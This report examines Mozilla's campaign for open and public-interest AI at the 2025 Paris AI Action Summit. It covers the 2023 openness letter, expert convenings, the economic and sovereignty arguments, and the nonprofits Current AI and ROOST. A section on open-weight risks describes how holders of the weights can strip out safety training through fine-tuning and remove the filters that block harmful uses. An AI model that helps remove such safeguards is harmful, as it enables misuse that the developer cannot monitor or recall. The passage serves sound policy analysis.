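# Mozilla's advocacy for open and public-interest AI at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

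## What Mozilla asked for and how it came to be heard

France hosted the AI Action Summit, an intergovernmental meeting on artificial intelligence, at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It was the third such summit, after Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. The organisers divided the work into five themes: public interest AI (the summit's term for AI that serves social needs), the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. In the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, they announced that almost 100 countries and more than a thousand people from companies and civil society would attend.

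Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, was among those who came to the summit to influence its outcome. It wanted governments to see openness in AI as helping safety, and to help pay for public alternatives to commercial AI. By the time the summit opened, Mozilla had been making that case to French officials and others for more than a year.

### Mozilla and the people who spoke for it

Mozilla is a nonprofit foundation that owns several companies. Mozilla Corporation makes Firefox, Mozilla.ai develops tools for open-source AI, Mozilla Ventures is an investment fund, and another company makes the Thunderbird email program.

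Three people spoke for the group around the time of the summit. Mark Surman is Mozilla's president and coordinates the separate organisations. Mitchell Baker co-founded Mozilla and ran the Corporation until February 2024. Brady (2024) reported in *Mozilla names new CEO as it doubles down on data privacy* that she stepped down to concentrate on AI and internet safety as chair of the foundation. Nabiha Syed is the foundation's executive director and previously led The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology. They judged the summit differently. Baker counted it among the most positive international meetings on AI so far, while Digital Journal introduced Syed's assessment with a list of missed opportunities, including labour disruption.

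The foundation went to Paris with a smaller staff, having cut about 30% of its workforce in November 2024 (Silicon Republic, *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure*, 2024). Engadget (2024) reported that the standalone advocacy division would close. A Mozilla spokesperson said advocacy remained "a central tenet" of the foundation's work. The Paris campaign continued after the cuts, with policy staff and outside partners running two of its main events.

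Mozilla also had a commercial reason to want open AI to succeed, because it hoped to sell in the market it was lobbying for. That does not make its arguments wrong. Shortly after the summit, Surman announced new board chairs and Baker's departure from the boards of the foundation and the Corporation. In the same post, Mozilla listed trustworthy, open-source AI among the things it must develop to keep its products relevant.

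### What "open" means in AI

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it responds. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and adapt it, because its developer has published the weights, though the training data and code may stay secret. Open-source AI is a stricter standard that requires the developer to release enough of the weights, the code and information about the data for others to use, study, change and share the system.

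How much openness is enough remains in dispute. The Open Source Initiative, a standards body for open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. OpenUK, a British industry group for open technology, reports in *AI Action Summit* (2025) that critics attacked the definition's rules on data disclosure and that the Free Software Foundation began drafting its own statement. OpenUK also reports that a new Open Source Alliance launched a separate definition of open weights at the Paris summit. Some researchers avoid the dispute by grading the openness of each component separately, an approach also taken at Mozilla's own expert meetings.

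A practical difference between open and closed models underlies most of the argument about safety. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can change it or switch it off, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### The 2023 letter and the quarrel over Bletchley

Mozilla's advocacy leading up to the Paris summit began with an open letter in October 2023, just before governments met at Bletchley Park. The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla coordinated with Columbia University, acknowledged that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. It said that proprietary technology carries the same risks, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It called the belief that only tight proprietary control could protect society from large-scale harm "naive at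 best, dangerous at worst".

The signatories also argued that if governments rushed into the wrong kind of regulation, they could concentrate power in the AI industry in a few hands and so damage competition and innovation. They wanted investment in a range of approaches, from open source to open science, so that independent researchers could study AI's risks, regulators could monitor large systems, and new developers could enter the field more easily.

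The letter is a statement of principle and proposes no particular law. Its signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open-source AI, which helps explain how it gathered 1,821 signatures from people who otherwise agree on little. Critics of the industry such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League signed it, and so did Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral AI, whose firms release open models and stood to lose from restrictions on them. The letter's weak point is its comparison of open models with proprietary ones. Both can do harm, but only the owner of a proprietary model can withdraw it afterwards, and the signatories did not address that difference.

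The French signatories mattered most for Mozilla's later access. Anne Bouverot signed as a member of the École Normale Supérieure, an elite university in Paris. President Emmanuel Macron later made her his special envoy for the summit, and she headed the summit team. Jean-Noël Barrot signed as France's minister for digital affairs. By the time of the summit he was foreign minister, and his department coordinated the French ministries' part in it. Both had endorsed Mozilla's position before France began preparing for the summit.

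In Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit*, a post of 12 February 2025, Baker wrote that at Bletchley "open source AI was framed as a risk" and that Paris had brought a major shift. Surman made the same complaint more harshly in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*.

The official text of the Bletchley meeting gives this claim little support. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through deliberate misuse or loss of control. They placed a particularly strong responsibility on the developers of such models, but did not mention open source or open models.

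Participants' remarks in the discussions were closer to Baker's account. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects summaries of eight roundtable discussions. The group led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities after release, and that this "merits particular concern" about misuse. But it also credited open models with transparency and with enabling research, and called for a discussion balancing the risks and benefits. Another group noted that open-source models can spread quickly across borders. Scientists in a third group wanted to debate open and closed release "not too heatedly", and warned against the concentration of power that the internet had produced.

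The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) recorded both sides of a debate over open-source models, which might pose particular safety risks but might also promote innovation and transparency, including in safety techniques. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quoted Yi's doubts about whether the open-source tradition could survive large AI models, but it also quoted China's vice minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, who called for making AI available to the public on open-source terms.

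OpenUK repeats a story that people said the words "open source" only twice at Bletchley. The British summaries make that count hard to believe, but the story probably conveys how marginal the subject felt to its supporters. Baker's sentence describes one roundtable well, but not the meeting's conclusions. The exaggeration was somewhat useful to Mozilla because a more hostile starting point made the change in Paris look larger.

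### From Columbia to the steering committee

After Bletchley, Mozilla set out to make its side's position in the debate more precise. On 29 February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia's Institute of Global Politics brought together over 40 researchers, company staff and campaigners for the first of two "Columbia Convenings". Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) reports that participants saw openness as concerning every layer of an AI system, from data and hardware to the user interface, and held that different kinds of openness serve different goals. They also recommended that policymakers look at marginal risk, meaning how much danger an open system adds compared with closed ones. This argument is more careful than the one in the 2023 letter, and it can count against release as well as for it, because a model with a dangerous ability that no other system offers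 would carry a high marginal risk.

The meeting led to a brief for policymakers and a paper, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), which surveys existing definitions of openness and then describes it component by component. The meeting also extended Mozilla's contacts. Baker, Surman and Syed took part, as did Martin Tisné, then chief executive of the philanthropic AI Collaborative, who became the summit's envoy for public interest AI.

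Mozilla arranged a panel at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris for the evening of 9 October 2024, with two French partners, Fondation Abeona and the AI and Society Institute. The invitation to Mozilla's *Unlocking the benefits of openness in AI* (2024) listed Baker, Mensch and Bouverot as speakers, all of whom had signed the 2023 letter. The hosts described openness as one of the key topics on the summit's agenda. None of the five official themes was called openness, so the description was partly an attempt to add it to the agenda.

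The second Columbia Convening took place in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, on the eve of a meeting of the government AI safety institutes. It covered practical safety issues, including gaps in existing lists of AI harms, open-source tools for developers, software that filters dangerous content, the risks of AI agents that act on the web, and ways for the public to help design safeguards. The day before the event, the organisers promised in *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety* (François, Bdeir and Péran, 2024) that its conclusions would "directly shape" the summit's agenda. This forecast has some support on safety tools, since Surman later credited Mozilla-funded Columbia research with laying the groundwork for ROOST, a nonprofit that launched at the summit.

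In December 2024, Mozilla, Fondation Abeona, the École Normale Supérieure and the Columbia institute held a workshop in Paris for the European side of the debate. Mozilla's *Navigating the Future of Openness and AI Governance* lists only 14 participants, three of them from Mozilla, but they include officials from France's competition authority and its telecoms regulator, Arcep, an analyst from the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), and a director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

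Participants spent much of the discussion on how to present the case. Some feared that policymakers saw "open source" as an ideology, and many preferred to speak of open models, data and tools, each with its own benefits and risks. Some suggested using the summit's phrase, "public interest AI", because it would mean more to officials. In the technical session, participants raised the difficulty researchers and start-ups had in getting the data they needed to recognise known child sexual abuse material and so remove it from training data.

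Workshop participants also made a weak argument for openness. They said that many of the feared harms had failed to appear after Meta's Llama model leaked. The leak of one early model is some evidence about models of that strength, but it cannot settle what would happen with much more capable ones, which were the main concern at Bletchley.

The San Francisco meeting and the Paris workshop were among around 100 events that carried the French government's "Road to the Summit" label. Baker's place on the summit's steering committee was rarer. She signed Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit* as a member of the committee, which brought together governments and international institutions with representatives of universities, business and civil society. The French government counted some 40 countries and institutions on it, while the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) gives some 30.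 The committee met five times and gave general guidance to five working groups under the thematic envoys, whose more than 700 participants prepared the results. Baker therefore had a voice in the summit's direction, but the French government did not describe her as having a vote or veto, and the summit's accounts do not show which of its choices she affected.

At the end of the summit, Mozilla hosted a reception at the Pavillon Élysée called *Shaping the AI Landscape beyond the Summit*, an official fringe event. Surman and Baker invited researchers and officials who had worked on the summit. In the invitation, they thanked their guests for months of work and proposed a network of experts for receptions before future summits.

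### The demands

Mozilla made its most ambitious request in September 2024, when it published *Public AI*, a paper by Nik Marda, Jasmine Sun and Surman. Marda, Mozilla's technical lead for AI governance, had come from the White House science office. "Public AI" is Mozilla's term for projects that would exist alongside commercial AI, as public broadcasters exist alongside commercial channels. Surman and two co-authors launched the paper with a post, *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* (2024), which named the Paris summit as a place where Mozilla would press the idea.

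The definition has three parts, which The Decoder's *Mozilla wants to build an AI ecosystem that serves the public good* explains as follows:

- Public goods are open and accessible resources at every level of AI development, including computing power, data, models and tools.
- Public orientation means attention to the needs of people and communities, especially those the market overlooks.
- Public use means giving priority to applications in the public interest, above all where private companies do little.

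The reasoning starts from a market failure in which companies build what is profitable, leaving work with high social value but low commercial value underfunded. Mozilla's examples were detecting illegal mining, software that helps citizens deliberate about policy, and matching cancer patients to clinical trials. The Mozilla Foundation's *Public AI* argues that society cannot rely on a few companies to build everything it needs from AI, or take the risk that they won't.

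Under this plan, governments would fund open infrastructure and research, take antitrust action, offer financial incentives for public AI, and protect workers throughout the industry, according to Tech Brew's *Mozilla wants to start a conversation about who controls AI*. The Decoder adds that governments would favor public AI in their purchasing. Mozilla asked private companies to release models and tools as open source, but did not want to replace them.

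Mozilla called for a "meaningful counterweight" to private AI, but public AI has far less money. By the paper's estimate, public AI labs such as the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, Kyutai in Paris and AI Singapore had received over $850 million in five years. Mozilla itself contrasted such sums with hundreds of billions of dollars in private investment. Even if that meant only $200 billion, the public labs' funding would equal less than half of one percent of it. Mozilla's launch post did not say how much money a counterweight would need. Independence from private companies is also hard to achieve. One of the paper's own examples, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, is an American pilot programme that gives researchers data and computing power in partnership with companies like Microsoft and Nvidia.

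The French organisers had identified much the same problems. For their public interest theme they listed inequality between those who control AI and those who use it, the concentration of progress among a few private actors, and missed chances to solve social problems such as cancer. Tisné's working group on the theme had been meeting since June 2024, three months before the paper came out, so it is more likely that the two sides drew on a shared circle of people and ideas than that the organisers got theirs from Mozilla. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, counted Mozilla as one of many organisations calling for public AI.

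The December workshop produced four recommendations for policymakers, narrower than the paper's and with a European slant:

- diversify AI development so that a few large corporations do not dominate it, using tools that range from public purchasing to policy on compute, meaning the chips and data centres that AI needs;
- invest in infrastructure and access to data, and share them out so that smaller developers outside the main technology centres can take part;
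- treat openness as a main route to AI that serves the public interest;
- make openness an explicit policy goal of the European Union.

Mozilla said it would raise all the workshop's issues at the summit, so these recommendations are the best guide to what it asked for there.

Mozilla also put its demands to the general public. In the Mozilla Foundation's *Sign the Petition*, supporters call for openness with safeguards against misuse, fair markets without monopolies, accountability through enforceable regulation, and AI as a public good that is accessible to all. The demand for accountability is the sharpest in any of these texts because it expressly rejects self-regulation by the industry. The petition is undated and mentions neither Paris nor the summit, so it cannot be established whether Mozilla launched it for the event. This affects any judgement of how hard Mozilla pressed governments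 for binding rules, because Mozilla did not reject self-regulation in the two texts it did connect with the summit, the launch post for *Public AI* and the workshop's recommendations.

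## Mark Surman's case for open-source AI

Mark Surman made Mozilla's case in interviews with Tech Brew, the news agency AFP, The Innovator and Euronews around the time of the summit. He talked mostly about competition, savings, safety and national independence, and said little about binding rules for the industry.

Surman used Mozilla's history to argue for competition in AI. In Tech Brew's *Mozilla president discusses the future of open-source AI and advocacy under Trump*, he recalled that Microsoft had taken control of the web 20 years earlier, and he credited Firefox with helping to create a web where developers could build without depending on Windows or Internet Explorer. He said that a very small set of companies was now taking control of AI and that open source could again keep the market competitive. The parallel is imperfect, because a browser costs almost nothing to run, whereas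 a large AI model occupies expensive chips whenever someone uses it. Newcomers who use free weights avoid the cost of training a model but still must pay to run it. In the developer survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), respondents named high infrastructure or computing costs more often than any other difficulty.

### The $8.8 trillion figure

Surman argued that open source had already saved businesses a great deal of money and could do so again in AI. He relied on *The Value of Open Source Software*, a Harvard Business School working paper of January 2024 by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, which the Linux Foundation sponsored.

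As The Stack explains, the researchers used a census of open-source components inside companies and scans of nearly nine million websites to find out which packages firms use. They counted the lines of code in each package and applied a standard costing model to estimate how many hours programmers would need to write it from scratch. This gave them two figures:

- Rewriting the most widely used packages once, for everyone to share again, would cost $4.15 billion.
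- If open source did not exist and each company had to write its own version of every package it used, the total cost would be $8.8 trillion.

The second figure is about 2,100 times the first because the researchers multiplied the cost of each package by the number of companies using it. Surman explains both figures correctly in his interview in The Innovator. In AFP's report, published in The Peninsula as *Open source key to unlocking AI's potential* (2025), he points to $4 billion of work on tools that "went on to create almost $9 trillion in value".

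AFP's wording is wrong because $8.8 trillion is a replacement cost, the amount companies would have to pay for duplicated work, not an amount anyone has earned or produced. A company may gain far more from a package than it would cost to write, or so little that it would rather do without. The researchers put all spending on software in 2020 at $3.4 trillion, so the duplicated work would cost more than two and a half times what companies actually spent. Surman later came close to the same mistake in *Mozilla President*, an article for Fortune, when he wrote that open source had "created" over $8.8 trillion in value to users, although he went on to explain that the figure concerned what firms would otherwise have to spend (Surman, 2026).

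Whitacre (2024) raised a deeper objection to the $8.8 trillion estimate in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, pointing out that if open source vanished, companies would not all write their own copies, because somebody would start selling replacements. In an appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues considered a case where a single firm rebuilds each package and charges for it, and they arrived at only $177 million. That seems too low as a measure of value, since it is a small fraction of what they thought the software would cost to write once. But the two estimates differ by a factor of about 50,000, so the result depends almost entirely on the scenario assumed. Hoffmann and colleagues thought $8.8 trillion was an underestimate because their data left out operating systems.

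The paper also measured ordinary software from the end of 2020, so it can support a claim about AI only by analogy. Nagle's later work with Daniel Yue of the Georgia Institute of Technology is more relevant. According to MIT Sloan, they found that open models reach about 90% of the performance of closed ones on release and cost 87% less to run. Yet open models handled only about 20% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers would save about $25 billion a year if they switched wherever it made sense. This is far less than $8.8 trillion, but it is better evidence for Surman's argument because it is based on the prices of products that customers can choose between today.

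Surman also cited a survey Mozilla had run with the consultancy McKinsey and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, in which 76% of more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers expected their organisations to use more open-source AI. Expectations are weak evidence, especially when an advocate collects them, but developers did take up open models. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blamed on a lack of good tools. In 2025, Surman had similarly told The Innovator that the obstacle was ease of adoption, not a shortage of open components.

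### The hotdog and the definition

Surman wanted more from developers than downloadable weights. He compared open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, to a street hotdog, which the buyer can recognise without knowing what is in it. Davies, in *How Europe could 'leap ahead' in the global AI race*, reported a second version for Euronews, in which the customer can change all the condiments but does not know where the meat, which stands for the training data, comes from. Anyone with the weights can adjust how a model behaves, but the weights don't show whether its developer had the right to use the text it learned from. Surman thought this right would matter commercially as more copyright owners went to court, and that Europe could get ahead by building good models on clean and legal data.

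He was less exact about the standard he wanted companies to meet. In The Innovator he said that the Open Source Initiative's definition has three parts, namely weights, data and tools, and that the data must be transparent enough for someone to retrain the model "using the same data". The text of the Open Source Initiative asks for less. A developer must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, and need not hand over all the data itself. Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, sorts training data into four classes with different duties:

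| Class of data | What it covers | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy and pass on | Share it |
| Public | Data that others can inspect while it remains available | Say in full where to find it |
| Obtainable | Data that others can get, sometimes for a fee | Say in full where to get it |
| Unshareable | Data that the developer cannot lawfully pass on, such as personal information | Describe it in detail |

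The last class exists mainly for fields such as medicine. A hospital could not publish its patients' records, but another hospital could use a good description of them to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own records. Critics wanted full access to all data, and the Open Source Initiative answered that this would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche.

Surman's summary is therefore too strict about data. It is also too lenient about code, because he mentioned tools for tuning a model, while the definition requires the complete code for training and running it, including the code that filtered the data. He was probably simplifying for an interviewer, since his colleague Ayah Bdeir, who led Mozilla's AI strategy, had described the data rule accurately. The Digital Insider's *Industry leaders back open-source AI definition* quotes her on recreating an equivalent system with "the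 same or similar data". His hotdog comparison is closer to the definition than his summary is, because it involves a full list of ingredients rather than the ingredients themselves.

Few models meet the standard. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, five passed, including OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, which supports Surman's choice of the institute as his example of full openness. Llama 2 failed, as did models from Microsoft, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. In August 2026 Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the definition requires. But Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, pointed to a public consortium in Switzerland that had trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

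By then Surman was promoting a different way to describe openness. In *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, a Mozilla post of 20 August 2026, he announced that Communications of the ACM had published a framework he co-authored, which grew out of the first Columbia Convening. The framework treats openness as a gradient, with no single level right for every system. This is more useful to a regulator than the hotdog analogy, because a government could require companies to disclose their data without requiring them to release their weights. It is also easier on companies, because the developer of a model like Llama 2, which fails the Open Source Initiative's test, can present any partial release as progress.

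### The forecast about Meta

Surman predicted in The Innovator that Meta would "ultimately" go fully open source and have to disclose what went into its models. He reasoned that a company's advantage comes from how well its products perform, not from the underlying model, so it can give the model away.

*Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) describes Meta's return to openness after a closed period. In August 2026, Meta released a fairly small model, Muse Glimmer, which SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) called open source. At the start of September, it launched the larger Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that the open-source exemption in the European Union's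 AI Act does not cover the most advanced models, so European law gave Meta little reason to open its strongest ones.

Then, on 15 October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) accurately calls the model "open-weight". The release returned Meta to roughly the position it held when Surman called its models a street hotdog. He gave no date for his forecast, so events cannot refute it, but they do count against his reasoning. If the underlying model gave a company no advantage, Meta would have had little reason to keep its models closed.

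### Shared tools and weights that nobody can recall

Surman argued for sharing the work of making AI safe. He told AFP that small companies and governments all need to do this work, and that a free toolkit, "a Lego box", would help them do it cheaply and well. ROOST was to provide such tools. In his Fortune article, he also argued that transparency makes AI safer because anyone can inspect it.

The main objection to releasing models openly is that it also helps people who do not want AI to be safe. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains this objection in detail. The report had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and the Mozilla Foundation was among its reviewers, though this does not mean that Mozilla endorsed it. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can undo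 this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of the forbidden behaviour. They can also delete the parts of the code that block harmful uses. The developer cannot monitor what happens on other people's computers. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but determined ones will find another copy. If the developer later discovers a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

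Surman's toolkit does not resolve this objection. A filter protects the customers of the company that installs it, but a person who wants to misuse a model will not install one. An open-source licence cannot forbid such misuse either, because the Open Source Initiative's definition guarantees the freedom to use a system for any purpose and leaves safety to a separate debate.

Developers can build some protection into a model before release. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, though it may weaken useful abilities. As a test, OpenAI fine-tuned its own open-weight models for harmful uses and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability. It is still uncertain how well such measures work against real attackers.

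The same report also supports much of what Surman said. Open weights let more researchers look for flaws, let people with sensitive data keep it on their own machines, and give poorer countries access to technology they could not afford to develop. For models too weak to be dangerous, Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may outweigh the risks. The main disagreement is therefore about the most capable models. For these, they warn about relying on marginal risk, the test that Mozilla's first expert meeting had recommended. If each new model adds only a little danger to what is already available, every release can pass while the total danger grows large.

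Surman's best reply came with the August 2026 framework. He wrote that nobody can judge safety from the weights alone, because the risk also depends on where and how people use a model, and on the safeguards, moderation and governance around it. This is a good answer for a bank or a ministry that runs an open model responsibly, but a weaker one for a malicious user, who controls the whole system and can remove every safeguard in it. Protection then has to come from outside the system. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can screen their orders for dangerous sequences, whichever model a customer has used. Bengio and colleagues list such screening among the ways societies can protect themselves, but they found little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against AI risks.

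The lag between a dangerous ability appearing in a closed model and in an open one also matters, because defenders can use that time to prepare. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year. By September, Mozilla put it at about four months. Mozilla presented the short lag as a success for open AI. It is a commercial success, but it also leaves everyone less time to prepare.

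### "Sovereignty through collaboration"

Nobody can recall open weights once they are released, which is an advantage for a government that fears losing access to AI. Surman built his most political argument on this fear. He told The Innovator that countries outside the United States and China could not achieve sovereignty alone, and would end up as "branch plants" of the two unless they worked together. After Macron announced €109 billion for AI infrastructure in France, Surman suggested that similar sums across the European Union could match or exceed American investment. Countries could share about 20% of the underlying infrastructure and each build their own systems on top. He hoped this would create a third AI bloc.

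Surman gave no calculation for the 20% figure and did not say what he counted as infrastructure, so the figure can't be checked. His point about fine-tuning is sounder. He said that a country wanting AI in its own language could add that language late in development by fine-tuning a shared model on local data. Bengio and colleagues also give minority languages as an example use of fine-tuning.

Speaking to Euronews, he proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but he did not want a single giant facility. Switzerland might contribute 10,000 of the chips it already had for research, Canada might contribute its research computers, and other partners such as Japan and India could join. Researchers would use the pooled machines to build open-source infrastructure. The plan is attractive because governments are already paying for the equipment,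 but other scientists are presumably already using it. The competition is also very large, and Davies compared the plan with Stargate, an American project with $500 billion in announced investment.

Surman adjusted his message to his audience. He told Tech Brew, an American publication, that the United States absolutely needed to invest more in its own open-source AI leaders, and he called the cause bipartisan. Both positions are compatible with wanting more open models everywhere, but a strong American open-source industry would make a third bloc less necessary.

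By June 2026, Surman could point to governments that were starting to support open source. In his Fortune article, he called for a coalition of "middle powers" and cited a British fund for open-source developers, the European Union's promise to favour open source in public purchasing, and Canada's new AI strategy, which gives it priority. He also had a better example of the danger of relying on technology that another country could switch off, because the US government had suspended access to Mythos, an American AI model. The suspension alarmed governments and companies that relied on such technology.

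Surman's evidence that the market was also moving was weaker, because the growth he offered as encouragement for a coalition independent of China came from Chinese models. He wrote that open-source models had grown from 1–2% of use on OpenRouter in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* attributes almost the same rise, from 1.2%, to Chinese open models alone, and gives their average share over the year as 13%.

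Demand for open models has since grown much further. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that their share on Vercel's gateway for developers rose from 28% in late June 2026 to 62% in late August, though a single gateway cannot represent the whole market. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used on OpenRouter in August, seven of them built by Chinese companies.

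The United States has begun to catch up. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged in October that Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection, had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Without those two, he wrote, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. Europe's main entry was Mistral's Large 4, which had only been announced when Lambert wrote. Mistral released its weights later that month.

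Surman was therefore right that users would want open models, but few of the leading ones come from the third bloc he hoped for. A country that builds on Chinese or American weights can keep its copy permanently, but it depends on a foreign company for the next version, and such a company can change its plans quickly, as Meta has shown.

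## Current AI and ROOST, the two organisations Mozilla endorsed

Mozilla wanted nonprofits to do some of the work of building AI, which can make countries less dependent on foreign companies. At the Paris summit, it endorsed two new nonprofits, Current AI and ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools). Current AI is a partnership of governments, foundations and companies that funds public interest AI. ROOST builds free, open-source software for online services to protect people. Mozilla had helped start ROOST, but at first its support for Current AI was little more than praise.

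### Who pays for Current AI

Current AI launched on 11 February 2025 with $400 million. Lomas's *Google-backed public interest AI partnership launches with $400M+ for open ecosystem building* described this money as pledges and reported a plan to raise $2.5 billion more over five years. The MacArthur Foundation, an American philanthropy that helped found Current AI, says $2.5 billion is the total, which is probably right.

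The MacArthur Foundation's press release for the launch, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists seven core partners: the French government, Google, Salesforce, the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, and the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. Eight more countries, including Germany, Switzerland, Kenya and Chile, joined as partners. A third group, called "supporters", included Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and the Japanese start-up Sakana AI. In *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, Kahn (2025) took the label to mean that the supporters had committed less money.

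France put in €100 million, about a quarter of the total, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. The press release also mentions investment by other governments but gives no amounts. Mozilla had asked governments to help pay for public alternatives to commercial AI, and France's contribution is the clearest example of one doing so at the summit.

Mozilla is not on any of the release's lists. The 11 business leaders who backed Current AI as "champions" included Arthur Mensch of Mistral, who had signed Mozilla's 2023 letter, but nobody from Mozilla. Baker welcomed the launch in her post for Mozilla, so Mozilla's support at that stage was a public endorsement.

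Current AI chose three areas of work: opening up useful local datasets in fields like health and education, promoting open standards and tools, and paying for audits and other ways of holding AI developers to account. Its founder, Martin Tisné, told Kahn that the bottleneck for public AI was data, not computing power. Much of the information that could help researchers to cure cancer, or citizens to analyse government policy, is not on the internet. Governments often hold it, or could collect it when companies cannot. Tisné also wanted small models for particular tasks, because they use less energy and are easier to check for bias. In his statement for the launch, President Macron said that Current AI would give its partners access to computing power, which is not among the three areas.

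Tisné had led the summit's work on public interest AI, founded Current AI out of that work, and ran one of its main funders, the AI Collaborative. His three roles probably helped Current AI start with so much money, but they also meant that few outsiders had tested the plan.

### What Current AI has done

Current AI took months to organise itself. It announced an interim committee on 13 May 2025 and began looking for its first chief executive on 16 July (Current AI, 2025). The job went to Ayah Bdeir, who had led Mozilla's AI strategy and had earlier founded the educational electronics company littleBits. At Mozilla she had helped to organise the second Columbia Convening, the expert meeting on openness and safety.

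Bdeir's aims are close to Mozilla's. She told TechCrunch that AI needs a public alternative, free to everyone like the World Wide Web. She also wants openness to extend beyond models and data to hardware, and in June 2025 she wrote an article for MIT Technology Review called "AI Hardware Must Be Open". Current AI now plans a complete set of open components, from chips to applications.

Current AI first focused on languages, because English dominates AI and about half of the world's languages are at risk of dying out. It worked with the Indian government's language unit to produce Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Anyone can build on the design.

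In June 2026 Current AI made its first grants, worth $3.2 million, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The Next Web reports that the projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, tools for auditing AI systems, and offline software that keeps Indigenous people's data inside their territory. The grants came 16 months after the launch and amount to 0.8% of the $400 million. Current AI has also spent money on staff and its own projects, so its total spending must be higher.

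The language projects also show a difficulty with treating openness as the route to public benefit. Bdeir objects that companies have trained models on missionaries' Bible translations in some Indigenous languages before the communities had agreed. A community that wants to decide who uses its language may not want its recordings in an open dataset, because recordings, like published model weights, can't be recalled once they are released. Bdeir acknowledges that none of the grantees has fully settled who owns the data.

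Mozilla first worked on a Current AI product in 2026, when it helped build Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that Current AI launched in July. Ten organisations, including Mozilla, Hugging Face and the MIT Media Lab, built the chatbot in seven weeks, each contributing a part such as safety tools or computing power. It runs on Apertus, a model whose weights, training data and training methods are all public. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

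EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* describes how Alpha Chat differs from commercial chatbots. Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person or encourage people to keep talking. It shows users how much time and energy they have spent and which tools it is using, and lets them delete all their data with one click. These features are easier to offer when nobody needs to profit from the time people spend on a service.

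Alpha Chat is still a prototype, the first result of a 12-month effort to build an easy-to-use product entirely from open-source parts. AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* introduced a second version with the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules." The speed of the work is good evidence that the open components work together, but not that many people will prefer the result to ChatGPT or that Current AI could afford to run it for that many users.

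Mozilla contributed to one project, Alpha Chat, which is a smaller commitment than funding Current AI or becoming a partner in it. Its most important contribution was probably Bdeir, although she took a job at Current AI and was not sent by Mozilla.

### ROOST

Mozilla was involved in ROOST from the beginning. Mozilla said in *ROOST*, a post from the week of the summit, that it had given "a small seed grant" for the Columbia University research that grew into the organisation, but did not give the amount. Camille François, the Columbia professor who had worked with Mozilla on the 2023 letter, announced the launch, and in *Launching ROOST* thanked Surman, Bdeir and Syed by name and wrote that Mozilla's team had been deeply involved since the work began. Surman also sits on ROOST's board, according to his biography on a Mozilla website.

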